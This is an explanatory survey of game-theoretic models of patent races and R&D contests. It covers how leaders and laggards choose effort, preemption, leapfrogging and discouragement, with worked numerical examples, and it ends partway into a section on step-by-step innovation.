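# How leaders and laggards behave in patent races and R&amp;D contests

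## Innovation races and the simplest model of them

An innovation race is a competition in which the first firm to make a discovery earns far more than any firm that makes it later. The standard case is the patent race, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the winner gets the sole right to sell it. A race does not require a patent, and Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues note in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that patents seldom shut out imitators altogether. On their account, a competition is a race if a firm's payoff jumps when it finishes just ahead of its rival instead of just behind. Much research competition has no such jump. If two carmakers each cut their production costs in proportion to what they spend on engineering, one may do better than the other, but its profit does not jump when it moves just ahead. Economists use the wider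 term R&D contest for any competition in which firms spend on research to raise their chance of a prize, with or without a patent.

Because research takes time, one firm in a race can get ahead of another. The leader is the firm with less expected work left before the goal, and the other firm is the laggard. Since the late 1970s, economists have modelled whether the leader works harder than the laggard or eases off, which of them takes on risky projects, when the laggard gives up, and whether a leader can ever safely slow down. Their models give conflicting answers, mostly because they make different assumptions about how research works or what a loser earns. The earliest models leave out the firms' positions, but they are still the place to start because they show how the mere presence of a rival affects a firm's effort.

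### Hazard rates, positions and equilibrium

These models are built on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. A laboratory with a constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year has a 39 per cent chance of success in its first year and succeeds after two years on average.

The position, or state, of a race is whatever part of its history still affects what happens next. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, it is the research experience each firm has built up. In other models, it is the number of steps each firm has completed.

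In a Nash equilibrium, each firm's plan is a best reply to the other firms' plans, but a plan can include threats that the firm would never carry out. For example, a laggard might threaten to continue its research whatever happens, and a leader who believed this would quit. Fudenberg and colleagues rule out such outcomes by allowing only plans that remain best replies at every point in the race. This requirement usually takes the form of feedback equilibrium (also called Markov perfect equilibrium), in which each firm's effort is its best reply at every position the race can reach.

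### A race without memory

According to Vickers (1985), *Patent Races and Market Structure*, economists before 1979 mostly studied a single firm planning its research against rivals whose behaviour the modeller had fixed. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, instead modelled every firm as choosing its effort while taking the others' choices into account. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that a firm's hazard rate of discovery depends only on its chosen effort, not on the work it has already done. In such a memoryless race, a firm that has searched for ten years without success has the same chance of discovery tomorrow as a firm that started today, provided they make the same effort.

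Lee and Wilde (1980), replying to Loury in a paper also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, gave the model a convenient form in which firms pay for research as they go. A firm picks a success rate h (its hazard rate of discovery) and pays c(h) per year until some firm makes the discovery. The winner gets a prize worth V and the others get nothing. The firm's rivals have a combined success rate H, the interest rate is r, and the value to the firm of being in the race is v.

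Over a short stretch of time, three things can change the firm's fortunes. It pays its research bill. With chance h per unit of time it wins, gaining V but giving up v, since the race is over. With chance H a rival wins and the firm loses v. For v to be the right valuation, the interest on it has to equal the expected flow of gains and losses:

r·v = h(V − v) − H·v − c(h)

Collecting the terms in v gives

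v = (hV − c(h)) / (r + h + H)

The numerator is the firm's expected net income per year of racing. The denominator adds the interest rate to the rates at which the firm and a rival succeed, because interest discounts future income and either firm's success ends it.

The best reply follows from the first equation. The firm raises h until the cost of a little more speed equals what winning would bring, which is the prize less the value of the position it would give up:

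c′(h) = V − v

Here c′(h) is the marginal cost of speed. If the rival speeds up, H rises and v falls, because the firm is more likely to lose the race. The firm then gives up less when the race ends, so V − v is larger and it works harder. Each firm's effort therefore rises with the other's. A firm with no rival can wait because the prize will still be there next year, while a firm with a fast rival could lose it in any month.

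### A worked example

This example applies the formulas above to a prize V = 100, an interest rate r = 0.1 a year, and a research cost c(h) = 50h² a year, so that c′(h) = 100h. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any actual industry. With R = r + H, the best reply is h = √(R² + 2R) − R.

A firm alone has H = 0 and chooses h ≈ 0.358. A second firm facing this rate would choose 0.603. The first firm's best reply to 0.603 is 0.676, and the replies keep rising by smaller amounts until they converge to about 0.696, where neither firm wants to change its rate. Vickers's general formula for any number of rivals gives the same figure. At these rates, each firm's value is about 30.4.

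Two firms that maximised their joint value would instead each choose a speed of about 0.270, slower even than the lone firm. Cost rises with the square of speed, so two slow laboratories cost less than one fast one.

| | Success rate per firm | Average wait for the discovery | Expected prize, discounted | Expected research cost, discounted | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 0.358 | 2.8 years | 78.2 | 14.0 | 64.2 |
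| Two firms racing | 0.696 | 0.7 years | 93.3 | 32.5 | 60.8 |
| Two firms maximising joint value | 0.270 | 1.9 years | 84.4 | 11.4 | 73.0 |

Racing brings the discovery more than a year sooner than the joint plan would, which raises the discounted value of the prize by about 9. But the two firms pay about 21 more in research costs, so they would have been better off as one firm with one laboratory.

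### The race as a contest

In a memoryless race, each firm's success rate is constant, so a firm's chance of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. That chance is the same no matter when the first discovery comes.

Economists call a rule that turns efforts into chances of winning a contest success function. In the Tullock contest, a player's chance of winning is their own effort divided by total effort. Gordon Tullock devised this contest to study lobbying for government favours. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar 2018) sets out the simplest version, with a prize of 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort. When n identical players choose at the same time, each spends (n − 1)/n², so two players together spend half the value of the prize and ten players spend nine tenths of it. In an all-pay contest, by contrast, the player with the highest effort wins for certain.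 In a rank-order tournament, the player with the highest output wins, and output depends on both effort and luck.

Loury's race is a Tullock contest in which the interest rate is added to the firms' efforts in the denominator. Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, likens the interest rate to "the house" in gambling, an extra player who never spends anything but has some chance of taking the prize. Discounting at 10 per cent a year has the same effect on a firm's calculations as a 10 per cent annual hazard that the prize will vanish. With the success rates in the worked example, each firm has a 46.6 per cent share of the prize in this discounted sense, and the house has the remaining 6.7 per cent, which is the value lost through waiting.

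The equivalence is exact only when firms pay for their research in one lump at the start, as they do in Loury's model and in Dasgupta and Stiglitz's. Loury found that each firm does less research as the number of rivals grows, though the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are at work. Lee and Wilde, who assume a running cost instead, found that each firm does more. With a lump-sum cost, an extra rival lowers a firm's chance of winning and leaves its cost unchanged, so the firm does less research. With a running cost, the extra rival also shortens the time for which the firm has to pay.

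The lump-sum result also has an exception. Jensen shows that when a rival becomes stronger, a firm raises its effort if it has at least an even chance of taking the prize, counting the house among its opponents, and cuts back if its chance is less than even. In a race between two or more identical firms, each has less than an even chance, so they all cut back.

The contrast between the two cost assumptions is weaker than it looks, because one measures total cost and the other cost per year. Vickers, following an observation by Jennifer Reinganum, notes that under running costs a firm can work faster and still expect to spend less in total, since the race is shorter. In the worked example, adding a third firm raises each firm's success rate from 0.696 to 0.809 and lowers its expected research spending from 16.2 to 13.0.

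In Reinganum's own model, published in 1981 and 1982, firms chose whole paths of effort over time and could respond to each other's accumulated knowledge. In equilibrium they ignored that knowledge and increased their effort as the game went on. Vickers traced this increase to two technical choices. Reinganum discounted research costs but not the prize, so the prize grew relative to the cost of pursuing it, and she ended the game at a fixed date. When Vickers discounted both and let the final date go to infinity, effort became constant and the solution was identical to Lee and Wilde's.

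### What racing wastes

In all of these models, rivalry pushes research beyond the level that would maximise the firms' joint value. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, explains that each additional dollar a firm spends brings it closer to winning and its rival closer to losing, and the firm ignores the second effect. In his numerical example, racing firms work almost twice as hard as colluding ones would (0.167 against 0.085) and lose about 12 per cent of the joint value, compared with 17 per cent in the worked example above, which has a larger prize and a higher interest rate. Doraszelski also shows how much these results depend on the assumption that the loser gets nothing.

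Both firms would gain if both slowed down, but neither gains by slowing down alone. If one firm cuts its rate from 0.696 to 0.270 while its rival stays at 0.696, its value drops from 30.4 to 21.9 and the rival's rises to 42.6. If both cut to 0.270, each has 36.5, but either could then get 43.3 by speeding up to 0.567 while the other stayed at 0.270. An agreement to go slowly would therefore need some means of enforcement.

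The joint optimum counts only what the firms earn, so it may not be the best pace for society. Consumers usually gain from an invention too, and other researchers learn from it. Doraszelski cites estimates for 17 industrial innovations that put the median social rate of return at 56 per cent, against 25 per cent for the innovating firms. On the other side, he notes that firms often patent around a core invention to block improvements by others. As a rough illustration, the racing firms' pace in the worked example would be right for society if the discovery were worth 554, about five and a half times the prize. If it were worth less, they would be moving too fast. The memoryless model also leaves out a benefit of racing, because it assumes that rivals merely duplicate each other's work. Belleflamme (2013), in *Patent races*, points to cases in which rivals have different ideas about how to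 solve the problem, so more entrants make it more likely that somebody succeeds at all.

### Nobody is ahead

The more serious limitation is that the model cannot be used to study how firms react to pulling ahead or falling behind. A firm's past research does not affect its chances, so if no one has succeeded by next year, the race will be the same then as it is today. Each firm therefore chooses the same effort every day, and neither gains a reason to quit that it did not have at the start. One firm can still be the favourite, for instance because its research is cheaper, but it cannot extend its lead by working hard, and its rival cannot catch up. Feedback equilibrium adds nothing here either, because the firms' positions never change. Fudenberg and colleagues denied that such a competition was a race, and Vickers agreed, because past efforts matter in a race.

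A firm can lead a race only if progress carries over from one day to the next, either because research comes in stages or because experience accumulates. These two kinds of carry-over affect the lagging firm quite differently.

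## When a lead makes rivals give up

Preemption means moving early, or being ahead, in a way that makes a rival give up or stay out. Fudenberg and colleagues built three models to study how big a lead a firm needs before its rivals quit. In one, any lead is enough, even a single day. They call this extreme case ε-preemption, because ε is the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. In the other two, a laggard can overtake the leader, so a small lead no longer settles the race.

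### A race in which nobody can overtake

In the model that produces ε-preemption, a firm's hazard rate of discovery depends only on its experience, the total time it has spent on research. Every active firm works at the same fixed intensity and pays the same cost per year, and a firm that stops cannot come back. One firm enters first, and the later entrant can never match its experience as long as the first firm keeps working.

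The laggard can still win, because discovery depends on chance at every moment. If the head start is short, the laggard's odds are nearly even. Fudenberg and colleagues use the word "leapfrogging" only for a laggard passing the leader in progress, which cannot happen in this model.

Their Proposition 1 has three conditions:

- a firm with the race to itself would expect to make a profit;
- two firms that both kept going until the discovery would both expect a loss;
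- one firm enters before the other.

In the only equilibrium under these conditions, the early firm continues until it makes the discovery and the late firm drops out at once, however short the gap between them. The two conditions on profit imply that research loses money at first, when the hazard rate is too low to cover its cost, and makes money later. If both firms could make a profit, neither would have a reason to quit.

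Suppose the prize is 100, research costs 20 a year, each year of experience adds 0.1 to a firm's annual hazard rate, and interest is zero. A lone firm would take about 4.0 years on average and spend 79 to win 100. If two firms started together and both stayed in, one would win after about 2.8 years on average. Each would have spent 56 for an even chance at the prize, and that chance is worth only 50.

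The proof works backwards from a later date. If both firms stayed in, their prospects would improve as the unprofitable early period passed. In the example, two level firms would break even by staying in once each had about four months of experience. A firm with a one-day head start reaches its break-even point slightly before its rival, and from then on it will never quit, whatever the rival does. The laggard has not yet reached its own break-even point and cannot drive the leader out. It quits because it would lose money by staying.

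Both firms can foresee this. The day before, the leader has no reason to quit either, because one more day of research costs little and will leave it alone in the race. The laggard therefore gains nothing by staying in that day and quits a day sooner. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the start, so the laggard never enters the race.

Proposition 1 shows that ε-preemption, which earlier economists had found only in races without chance, can also occur when luck affects the outcome. A laggard with a 49 per cent chance of winning still quits, because it can never become the favourite.

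### Two stages and the chance to leapfrog

Fudenberg and colleagues then split the research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention, such as a working concept, before it can start on the patentable design. Everyone learns immediately when a firm completes the first stage. In the version they solve in detail, the hazard rate rises with experience in the first stage and stays constant in the second.

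The laggard can now leapfrog its more experienced rival. If it happens to finish the first stage first, it becomes the more likely winner of the patent, and its advantage may be large enough to make the rival quit.

Suppose the second-stage hazard rate is θ, the prize is V, research costs c a year and the discount rate is r. A firm alone in the second stage has a position worth (θV − c)/(r + θ). If both firms are in the second stage, each position is worth (θV − c)/(r + 2θ), which is less because a rival's success can also end the race. When one firm reaches the second stage first, the other must decide whether this smaller value justifies the remaining work. It carries on only if its first-stage experience is above a critical level, and otherwise quits.

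Proposition 2 gives three possible outcomes, depending on the parameters. The laggard may drop out at the start, which is ε-preemption again. It may do research until the leader reaches the critical level of experience and then quit. Or it may stay to the end, unless the leader completes the first stage before the laggard reaches the critical level.

In the second outcome, the laggard gives up even though nothing has visibly happened, because a lucky breakthrough has become less valuable to it. Up to that date, a laggard that finishes the first stage first will drive the leader out and have the second stage to itself. After that date, the leader has enough experience to carry on even if the laggard finishes the first stage first. The laggard then has no prospect of a monopoly, so if two firms cannot both profit, it drops out by the logic of Proposition 1.

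Adding stages to a race does not guarantee competition. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if the second stage has room for only one firm, finishing the first stage is like winning a patent. If firms can also raise their research intensity enough to compete away the value of finishing that stage first, ε-preemption returns at the start of the race.

### Rivals seen with a delay

In their third model, research progress involves no chance. The firms need a fixed number of steps to finish, and in each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than double the cost of one. It knows everything its rival did in earlier periods but not what the rival is doing now. If both firms reach the goal in the same period, the one with more total progress wins, and a coin toss decides a tie.

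A leader with no rival in sight would always take one step at a time, since that is cheaper. The gap between the firms determines what happens otherwise:

- When the laggard is two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the leader continues at the cheap pace.
- When the firms are level and not too far from the goal, both go at full speed.
- When the laggard is one step behind, and the goal is again not too far off, both firms randomise. The leader mixes the cheap pace with full speed, and the laggard mixes full speed with quitting.

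The firms randomise because of how each would respond if it could predict the other. If the leader were sure to go slowly, the laggard would sprint and catch up. If the leader were sure to sprint, the laggard would quit, and then the leader would have no need to sprint.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, taking one step costs 5 and taking two at once costs 12. The leader has one step left and the laggard has two. If the laggard takes two steps while the leader takes one, they tie, and the laggard has half a chance of the prize, worth 50. The laggard is indifferent between paying 12 for that chance and quitting if the leader takes one step 24 per cent of the time. The leader is indifferent between taking one step and two if the laggard quits 86 per cent of the time. With these probabilities, the laggard catches up only about 3 per cent of the time, but this small threat makes the leader pay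 for two steps about three times out of four.

When two firms start level, the model predicts a burst of research, after which only one firm remains. A bigger prize makes the burst last longer and the laggard more willing to try to catch up when the firms are close, but it makes no difference when the gap is two steps or more.

Competition survives here because the leader takes time to notice that its rival has sped up. If firms see each other's moves twice as often, and can take half as many steps in each period, the laggard stays in only when it is within half the original distance. As the delay shrinks towards zero, so does the largest gap at which a laggard will still compete, and in the limit the race returns to ε-preemption.

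In this model, the laggard's position is always worth exactly zero, however small the gap. Fudenberg and colleagues say this would not hold if discovery were uncertain enough and firms observed each other's progress only after a long enough delay. In Lee and Wilde's race, for example, firms never observe each other, and several can expect a profit.

### What "far enough ahead" means

The firms in these models differ only in their progress. In real industries, one firm may also value the prize more, borrow more cheaply or be better at research. Christopher Harris and John Vickers published a model of a race in 1985 that allows for all these differences, and Vickers sets it out in full in his thesis.

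The race in this model involves no randomness and no delay. Two firms take turns deciding how much to spend, and a firm's spending determines how far it moves towards the finish. The firms may differ in how much they value the prize, how heavily they discount the future, how efficiently they turn money into progress, and how far they have to go.

The solution again works backwards. For each firm, one can calculate the greatest distance from which it could finish in a single move without spending more than the prize is worth to it. If only one firm is within this distance, the other cannot win, because the first would respond to any approach by finishing immediately. Vickers calls such positions the first firm's safety zone. There the first firm moves to the finish as if it had no rival, and the rival spends nothing. If both firms are close enough to finish in one move, the position is a trigger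 zone and whoever has the next turn wins. One can then repeat the calculation further from the finish, with the edge of the safety zone in place of the finishing line, until every position belongs to a safety zone, a trigger zone, or a region where neither firm thinks the prize worth pursuing.

Real rivalry in this model therefore lasts at most one move. In a trigger zone, the firm whose turn it is spends enough to reach its safety zone, and the race is effectively over. As the time between moves gets shorter, the trigger zones shrink to nothing under fairly mild conditions, so almost every race is decided by the time it starts.

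The firm closer to the finish does not always prevail. When research costs rise with the square of speed and both firms discount the future equally, Vickers's analysis implies that a firm that values the prize four times as highly as its rival prevails from up to twice as far away. The rival knows that the prize is worth enough to the other firm to justify the cost of covering that distance. A lead in the laboratory may therefore fail to deter a competitor that can better afford the rest of the race because it is richer or values the prize more.

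Vickers compared this model with Fudenberg and colleagues' model of delayed observation and found that, broadly, firms in both compete vigorously only when they are close together in the race. He also acknowledged that his own results were stark partly because he assumed that each firm knows everything about the other.

### When every stage depends on luck

In all these models a laggard usually either races at full effort or quits. Studying how much effort each firm makes while both are still racing requires a model in which effort can vary continuously and luck can reverse the order at any stage. Grossman and Shapiro (1985) built one in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, published in the *Economic Journal* in 1987, by adding one intermediate step to Lee and Wilde's race. Each firm must make two equally difficult discoveries in sequence. Within a stage, past effort does not raise a firm's chance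 of success, but a firm that has made the first discovery is ahead of one that has not.

There are now four kinds of position. A firm can be level with its rival at the first stage, level at the last stage, ahead, or behind. Let S, E, A and B be the values of being at the start, even at the last stage, ahead and behind. If the leader's success rate is h and the laggard's is k, the same reasoning that gave the value of a one-stage race gives

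r·A = h(V − A) − k(A − E) − c(h)

r·B = k(E − B) − h·B − c(k)

The leader wins the prize at rate h, and at rate k the laggard catches up, which costs the leader the difference between being ahead and being even. The laggard draws level at rate k and loses everything at rate h. The rule for effort carries over too, with the gain from a firm's own next success in place of the gain from winning:

c′(h) = V − A for the leader, c′(k) = E − B for the laggard

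One solves the last stage first because E appears in both equations for the middle of the race, then uses A and B to solve the start.

The table applies this to the worked example from the one-stage race, with the same prize and interest rate and the same research costs at each stage.

| Position | Value to the firm | Gain from its next success | Success rate | Research cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
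| Both at the first stage (each firm) | 18.0 | 35.2 | 0.352 | 6.2 |
| One stage ahead | 53.1 | 46.9 | 0.469 | 11.0 |
| One stage behind | 5.5 | 24.9 | 0.249 | 3.1 |
| Both at the last stage (each firm) | 30.4 | 69.6 | 0.696 | 24.2 |

The leader works almost twice as hard as the laggard because its next success is worth almost twice as much. If the leader succeeds, it collects 100 and the race ends. If the laggard succeeds, it only draws level, a position worth 30.4 because both firms must still spend heavily to win. Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader outspends the laggard in their model whatever the parameters. A key step in the proof is that being tied at the last stage is worth less than half the prize to each firm, because the two firms use up part of the prize in racing for it.

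At these rates the leader makes the final discovery before the laggard has finished the first stage about 65 per cent of the time. In the other 35 per cent the laggard catches up and the firms have equal chances, so the leader wins about 83 per cent of the time overall.

Grossman and Shapiro also prove that effort is highest when the firms are level at the last stage. A leader that loses its advantage has more to gain from its next success than before, because its position is now worth 30.4 instead of 53.1. The former laggard is now competing directly for the whole prize. Each firm also works harder because the other does. Firms that are level at the start put in less effort, since the next success brings only a lead.

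They could not prove how the firms change their efforts when one of them first takes the lead. The new leader is closer to the prize, which makes each unit of effort more valuable when the future is discounted. In the example, this alone would lead a firm with no rival to raise its effort from 0.272 in the first stage to 0.358 in the second. But the leader's rival may slow down or leave, which gives the leader less reason to hurry.

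Grossman and Shapiro ran simulations over a wide range of prizes, costs and interest rates. Typically the new leader sped up and the laggard slowed down, as in the table. They never found a laggard that sped up on falling behind in these simulations, but they could construct a special case where it does, with no discounting and only two speeds for each firm. Each firm prefers to go slowly as long as the other does, and the first success makes both go fast.

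A laggard in this model may also quit, but only if it must pay a fixed cost to stay active. Suppose each laboratory in the example has a fixed cost of 4 a year on top of its other costs. Catching up is then no longer worth the expense, so the firm that loses the first stage closes its laboratory. Because the first stage now decides who wins the prize, both firms work at 0.450 during it instead of 0.352. The winner then eases off slightly to 0.439, which it can do safely because it no longer has a rival.

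Harris and Vickers later studied races that involve chance and can have any number of stages. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) gives conditions under which the leader makes more effort than the follower and both firms' efforts rise as the gap between them narrows. In a numerical example in Vickers's thesis, firms competed hardest when they were close together and had few stages left. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, another two-stage model, the leader also invests more and rivalry intensifies in the later stage.

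Economists call it increasing dominance when the leader invests more than the laggard, and action-reaction when the laggard invests more. According to Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, increasing dominance and ε-preemption both imply a short, intense battle at the start, after which the winner finishes the project more or less undisturbed. That description is a little strong for Grossman and Shapiro's race, where the laggard in the example still wins one time in six.

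### The discouragement effect

A laggard that could still win may cut back its effort, which is called the discouragement effect. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, explains it by what the laggard would face after catching up. A player weighs the effort of winning one step against the improvement in its position, and that improvement is small if the player then faces another hard contest.

The effect is strongest when each step is an all-pay contest in which the player who spends more always wins. Suppose two players each need one more step to win a prize of 1. In equilibrium their combined spending averages 1, so being level is worth nothing to either. If one player instead needs two steps and the rival needs one, the player who is behind gets nothing by losing the next step and only reaches the worthless level position by winning it. That player therefore makes no effort, and the leader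 wins the prize with almost no effort.

When each player needs two more steps to win, whoever takes the next one effectively wins everything, so they fight as if it were the last. Konrad stresses that discouragement therefore reduces effort in lopsided positions and increases it in the level positions that come before them.

The effect is less extreme if each step is a Tullock contest, in which the player who spends less can still win. When each player has one step left, each spends a quarter of the prize, and the position is worth a quarter of the prize to each. A leader one step ahead is therefore competing for three-quarters of the prize, the difference between winning it and falling back to a tie, while the laggard is competing for the quarter that a tie is worth. The laggard keeps competing but spends only a third as much as the leader, who wins that step three times out of four. Including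 the cases in which the laggard draws level and then loses, the leader wins the race about 88 per cent of the time.

The size of the effect therefore depends on how much luck matters at each step and on what players gain along the way. If each step carries a small prize, even a player far behind has a reason to continue. For example, a tennis player who is losing a final may keep trying because they would rather lose by three sets to two than by three to nil.

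The models so far assume that everyone knows how much the prize is worth. *Fighting for Lemons* considers players who each have private information about a prize of common value. When a player loses a step, the rival's effort suggests that the rival thinks highly of the prize, which can offset the discouragement of falling behind. Fudenberg and colleagues had earlier considered private information about how efficient each firm is at research. Firms that do not know each other's efficiency may compete for a while until the less efficient ones drop out, without any leapfrogging.

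Laboratory evidence on these predictions is mixed. In the experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tied players made the most effort and laggards the least. But *Racing with uncertainty*, an earlier test of Harris and Vickers's model, found that leaders did not outspend laggards who were close behind.

### A leader that slows down

A leader might want to slow down for reasons that these models leave out, such as checking its work. Suppose the leader in the two-stage example of Grossman and Shapiro's race stops for one year while the laggard keeps working at a rate of 0.249. The laggard has a 22 per cent chance of catching up in that year. The pause lowers the leader's chance of eventually winning from 83 to 75 per cent and the value of its position from 53.1 to 43.9.

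If the laggard draws level, the race becomes much fiercer than it was before the pause. The firms' combined research spending rises from 14 to 48 a year, their combined success rate nearly doubles, and the expected wait for the discovery is under nine months. If the former leader then slows down alone, it loses heavily. A leader should therefore go slowly only while it is ahead, and end the pause before its rival catches up. A leader that is only one stage ahead cannot be sure of doing this, because the laggard's breakthrough may come at any moment.

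A pause does slow the laggard, since a firm that expects the leader to stand still until it catches up has less reason to hurry. In the example, the laggard would cut its rate from 0.249 to 0.166 and take about six years on average to draw level, at which point the fierce phase starts.

In models where a lead makes the laggard quit, the leader seems to have more freedom, but the laggard stays out only because it expects the leader to answer any challenge. With delayed observation and a two-step lead, the leader can safely take one step per period, because a laggard that came back at full speed would still be one step behind after the first period, in time for the leader to respond. If the leader stood still for that period, the laggard would draw level. A leader that publicly committed to a slow pace, whatever its rival did, would also remove the threat that was keeping the rival out. Proposition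 1 avoids this problem only by assuming that a firm that has dropped out can never return.

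## When the laggard works harder and the leader eases off

In a race with stages, finishing a stage makes a firm's next effort more valuable, so the leader tends to work harder than the laggard. Past research can also give a firm some chance of success whatever it does next. A laboratory with a hundred experiments under way may make the discovery this year even if it starts no new ones. In 2003 Doraszelski built a model of a patent race on this idea, and in most versions of it the laggard eventually outspends the leader.

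### A race with a stock of knowledge

Each firm in the model has a stock of knowledge, z, built up by its past research. It chooses a current effort, u, which adds to the stock, while the firm forgets a fraction δ of what it knows each year:

yearly change in z = u − δz

The firm's hazard rate of discovery depends on both:

h = λu + γz^ψ

λ measures how much current effort helps and γ how much past effort helps. The exponent ψ sets the returns to knowledge, which are diminishing if ψ is below 1, constant if it equals 1 and increasing if it is above 1. When γ is zero, past effort doesn't help and the race is memoryless.

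The stock can represent experience, which a firm loses as staff leave, or experiments in progress. If a laboratory grows bacterial cultures, for example, u is the number it starts now and z is the number still growing, any of which may turn out to be the discovery.

If V is the value of the firm's position and P the winner's payoff, the firm's best effort satisfies

c′(u) = λ(P − V) + ∂V/∂z

The first term on the right is the motive from the memoryless race, which is that more effort today may win the prize today. The second is the value of one more unit of knowledge, which helps the firm win later if today's effort fails.

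No formula solves these equations, so Doraszelski solved them numerically for five main examples and then for 1,458 combinations of assumptions. In the main examples the race lasts three years on average, firms forget 20 per cent of their knowledge a year, and the loser earns a fifth of what the winner does.

### The pure knowledge effect

A simplified version of the model, based on the earlier example with a prize of 100, shows why a large stock reduces effort. One firm now has a stock that adds 0.5 to its annual hazard rate, and the other has none. The stock neither grows nor decays, so only the first of the two motives applies.

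| | Effort | Total hazard rate | Research cost per year | Chance of winning | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm, no stocks | 0.696 | 0.696 | 24.2 | 50% | 30.4 |
| Leader, with the stock | 0.527 | 1.027 | 13.9 | 58% | 47.3 |
| Laggard, without it | 0.750 | 0.750 | 28.1 | 42% | 25.0 |

The leader's position is already worth 47.3, so an immediate win would add only 52.7. The laggard would gain 75, and it spends twice as much as the leader. Doraszelski uses the term "pure knowledge effect" for a firm's tendency to cut back as its own knowledge stock grows. This effect does not depend on having a rival. In this example, a lone firm that acquired the same stock would cut its effort from 0.358 to 0.148.

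The second motive usually weakens too. A firm with a very large stock of knowledge is almost certain to win, so adding to it is worth almost nothing. In Doraszelski's example where only past effort counts (λ = 0), the laggard still spends more than the leader, but by a smaller margin than when current effort also counts.

Grossman and Shapiro's race differs from Doraszelski's in what past work does for the leader. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a firm that has finished the first stage still has no chance of the prize without further effort, but finishing that stage makes further effort worth more. In Doraszelski's, knowledge partly replaces effort because their contributions to the hazard rate are added together. A referee compared the extreme case to someone who earns a doctorate and then makes great discoveries without doing any more work. Doraszelski accepted that the formula matters.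 If the contributions were multiplied, knowledge would be useless without current work, and the leader would have more reason to keep investing.

### Increasing returns and the early race

With increasing returns, each addition to a firm's stock of knowledge raises its hazard rate by more than the last one did. This strengthens the second motive for a firm that already knows a lot, and early in the race that motive can outweigh the pure knowledge effect. In Doraszelski's main example with increasing returns, the leader may outspend the laggard while both stocks are small. Once the two stocks together reach about 60 per cent of their combined long-run level, the laggard always spends more.

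Doraszelski simulated this example with one firm starting at half the long-run stock and the other at zero. The laggard at first spent less than the leader, then raised its spending sharply and overtook the leader, whose spending fell throughout.

In Doraszelski's wider set of calculations, the laggard outspent the leader at every position he checked when returns were constant, apart from a few cases he set aside for numerical problems. With increasing returns, this was true in only 13 per cent of cases. The knowledge gap still narrowed at every position in 68 per cent of the increasing-returns cases, partly because the firm with more knowledge loses more of it through forgetting.

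### How far the laggard catches up

When a leader is far enough ahead, it may do so little research that its stock of knowledge shrinks. It increases its research again once the laggard has closed some of the gap. The laggard can catch up in knowledge but cannot pass the leader, because two firms with equal stocks choose equal efforts from then on. The laggard can still win the race by luck while it is behind.

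The leader also keeps most of its advantage. In a simulation with constant returns, one firm began with one and a half times the long-run stock and its rival with nothing. If the race ended almost at once, the laggard had a 14 per cent chance of winning. Over the whole race its chance was 28 per cent, even though it worked harder than the leader throughout.

Doraszelski found that, under constant returns and for a given total stock of knowledge, the firms' combined spending is highest when they are far apart. Stage races and the laboratory experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* give the opposite result.

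### Replies to a rival's progress

Doraszelski calls a firm's response to a rival's gain in knowledge aggressive if the firm raises its spending and submissive if it cuts back. In his model, a firm responds aggressively if its own stock of knowledge is large enough and submissively if it is small, and a leader may respond either way. When only past effort counts, no laggard responds aggressively. When current effort also helps, some do.

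A laggard can try harder as the leader pulls away because the leader's progress means that the race will probably end soon. The laggard therefore expects to pay for extra research only briefly. The same reasoning explains why an extra rival raises each firm's effort in Lee and Wilde's race.

Firms' responses also depend on the size of the prize. In the constant-returns example, firms responded submissively when the prize was a tenth of its original value and aggressively when it was ten times larger. Doraszelski cites the Human Genome Project as a leader that responded aggressively. It moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera Genomics entered the race as the underdog in 1998.

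In his simulations, these responses were weaker than the pure knowledge effect. A leader spent less as its own knowledge stock grew, even when the laggard's gains gave the leader a reason to spend more.

### When the loser also earns something

Both firms do less research when the loser's payoff rises. If the loser can copy the discovery at once and earn as much as the winner, each dollar either firm spends brings the payoff closer for both, so each would prefer the other to pay. Doraszelski describes this as a change from a preemption game, in which firms spend too much, to a waiting game, in which they spend too little. A firm may then benefit when its rival learns more. But under constant returns, the laggard still outspent the leader whether the loser earned nothing, 20 per cent or 80 per cent of the winner's payoff.

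### Races without a final prize

In many industries, no single discovery ends the competition. Firms improve their products repeatedly, and whoever is ahead earns more for as long as the lead lasts. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, modelled this as a contest with a fixed number of periods. In each period a player is ahead, level or behind, and the two players divide a fixed total benefit according to their positions.

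In the last period, the leader and the laggard make the same effort, because the laggard gains as much by catching up as the leader loses by being caught. In the period before, the leader works harder. Both players work hardest when they are level, so if the laggard catches up, extra effort in the next period uses up part of its gain. If the leader stays ahead, it keeps its advantage and also avoids that extra effort.

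Rasmusen extended the result to any number of periods, but he noted that the proof of a crucial step was flawed and abandoned the paper without publishing it. The two-period result does not rely on that step. He also found that the differences in effort disappear if a laggard can take the lead without first drawing level.

In theory, competition in a race with no last period need not be fiercest when the firms are close. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly, with luck affecting the gap between them. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to put itself out of reach, and a firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and stop its rival from getting away. A firm with only a small lead is in neither situation. However, *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) reports laboratory tests of endless races in which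 investment was highest when the rivals were close.

### Escaping competition

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) presents another model of repeated innovation, in which firms sell competing products while they do research, and the profits they already earn affect how much they want to innovate. Two firms supply each industry, and each innovation lowers a firm's costs by one step. A laggard must draw level with the leader before it can move ahead, but it can do so with a single success, however far behind it is.

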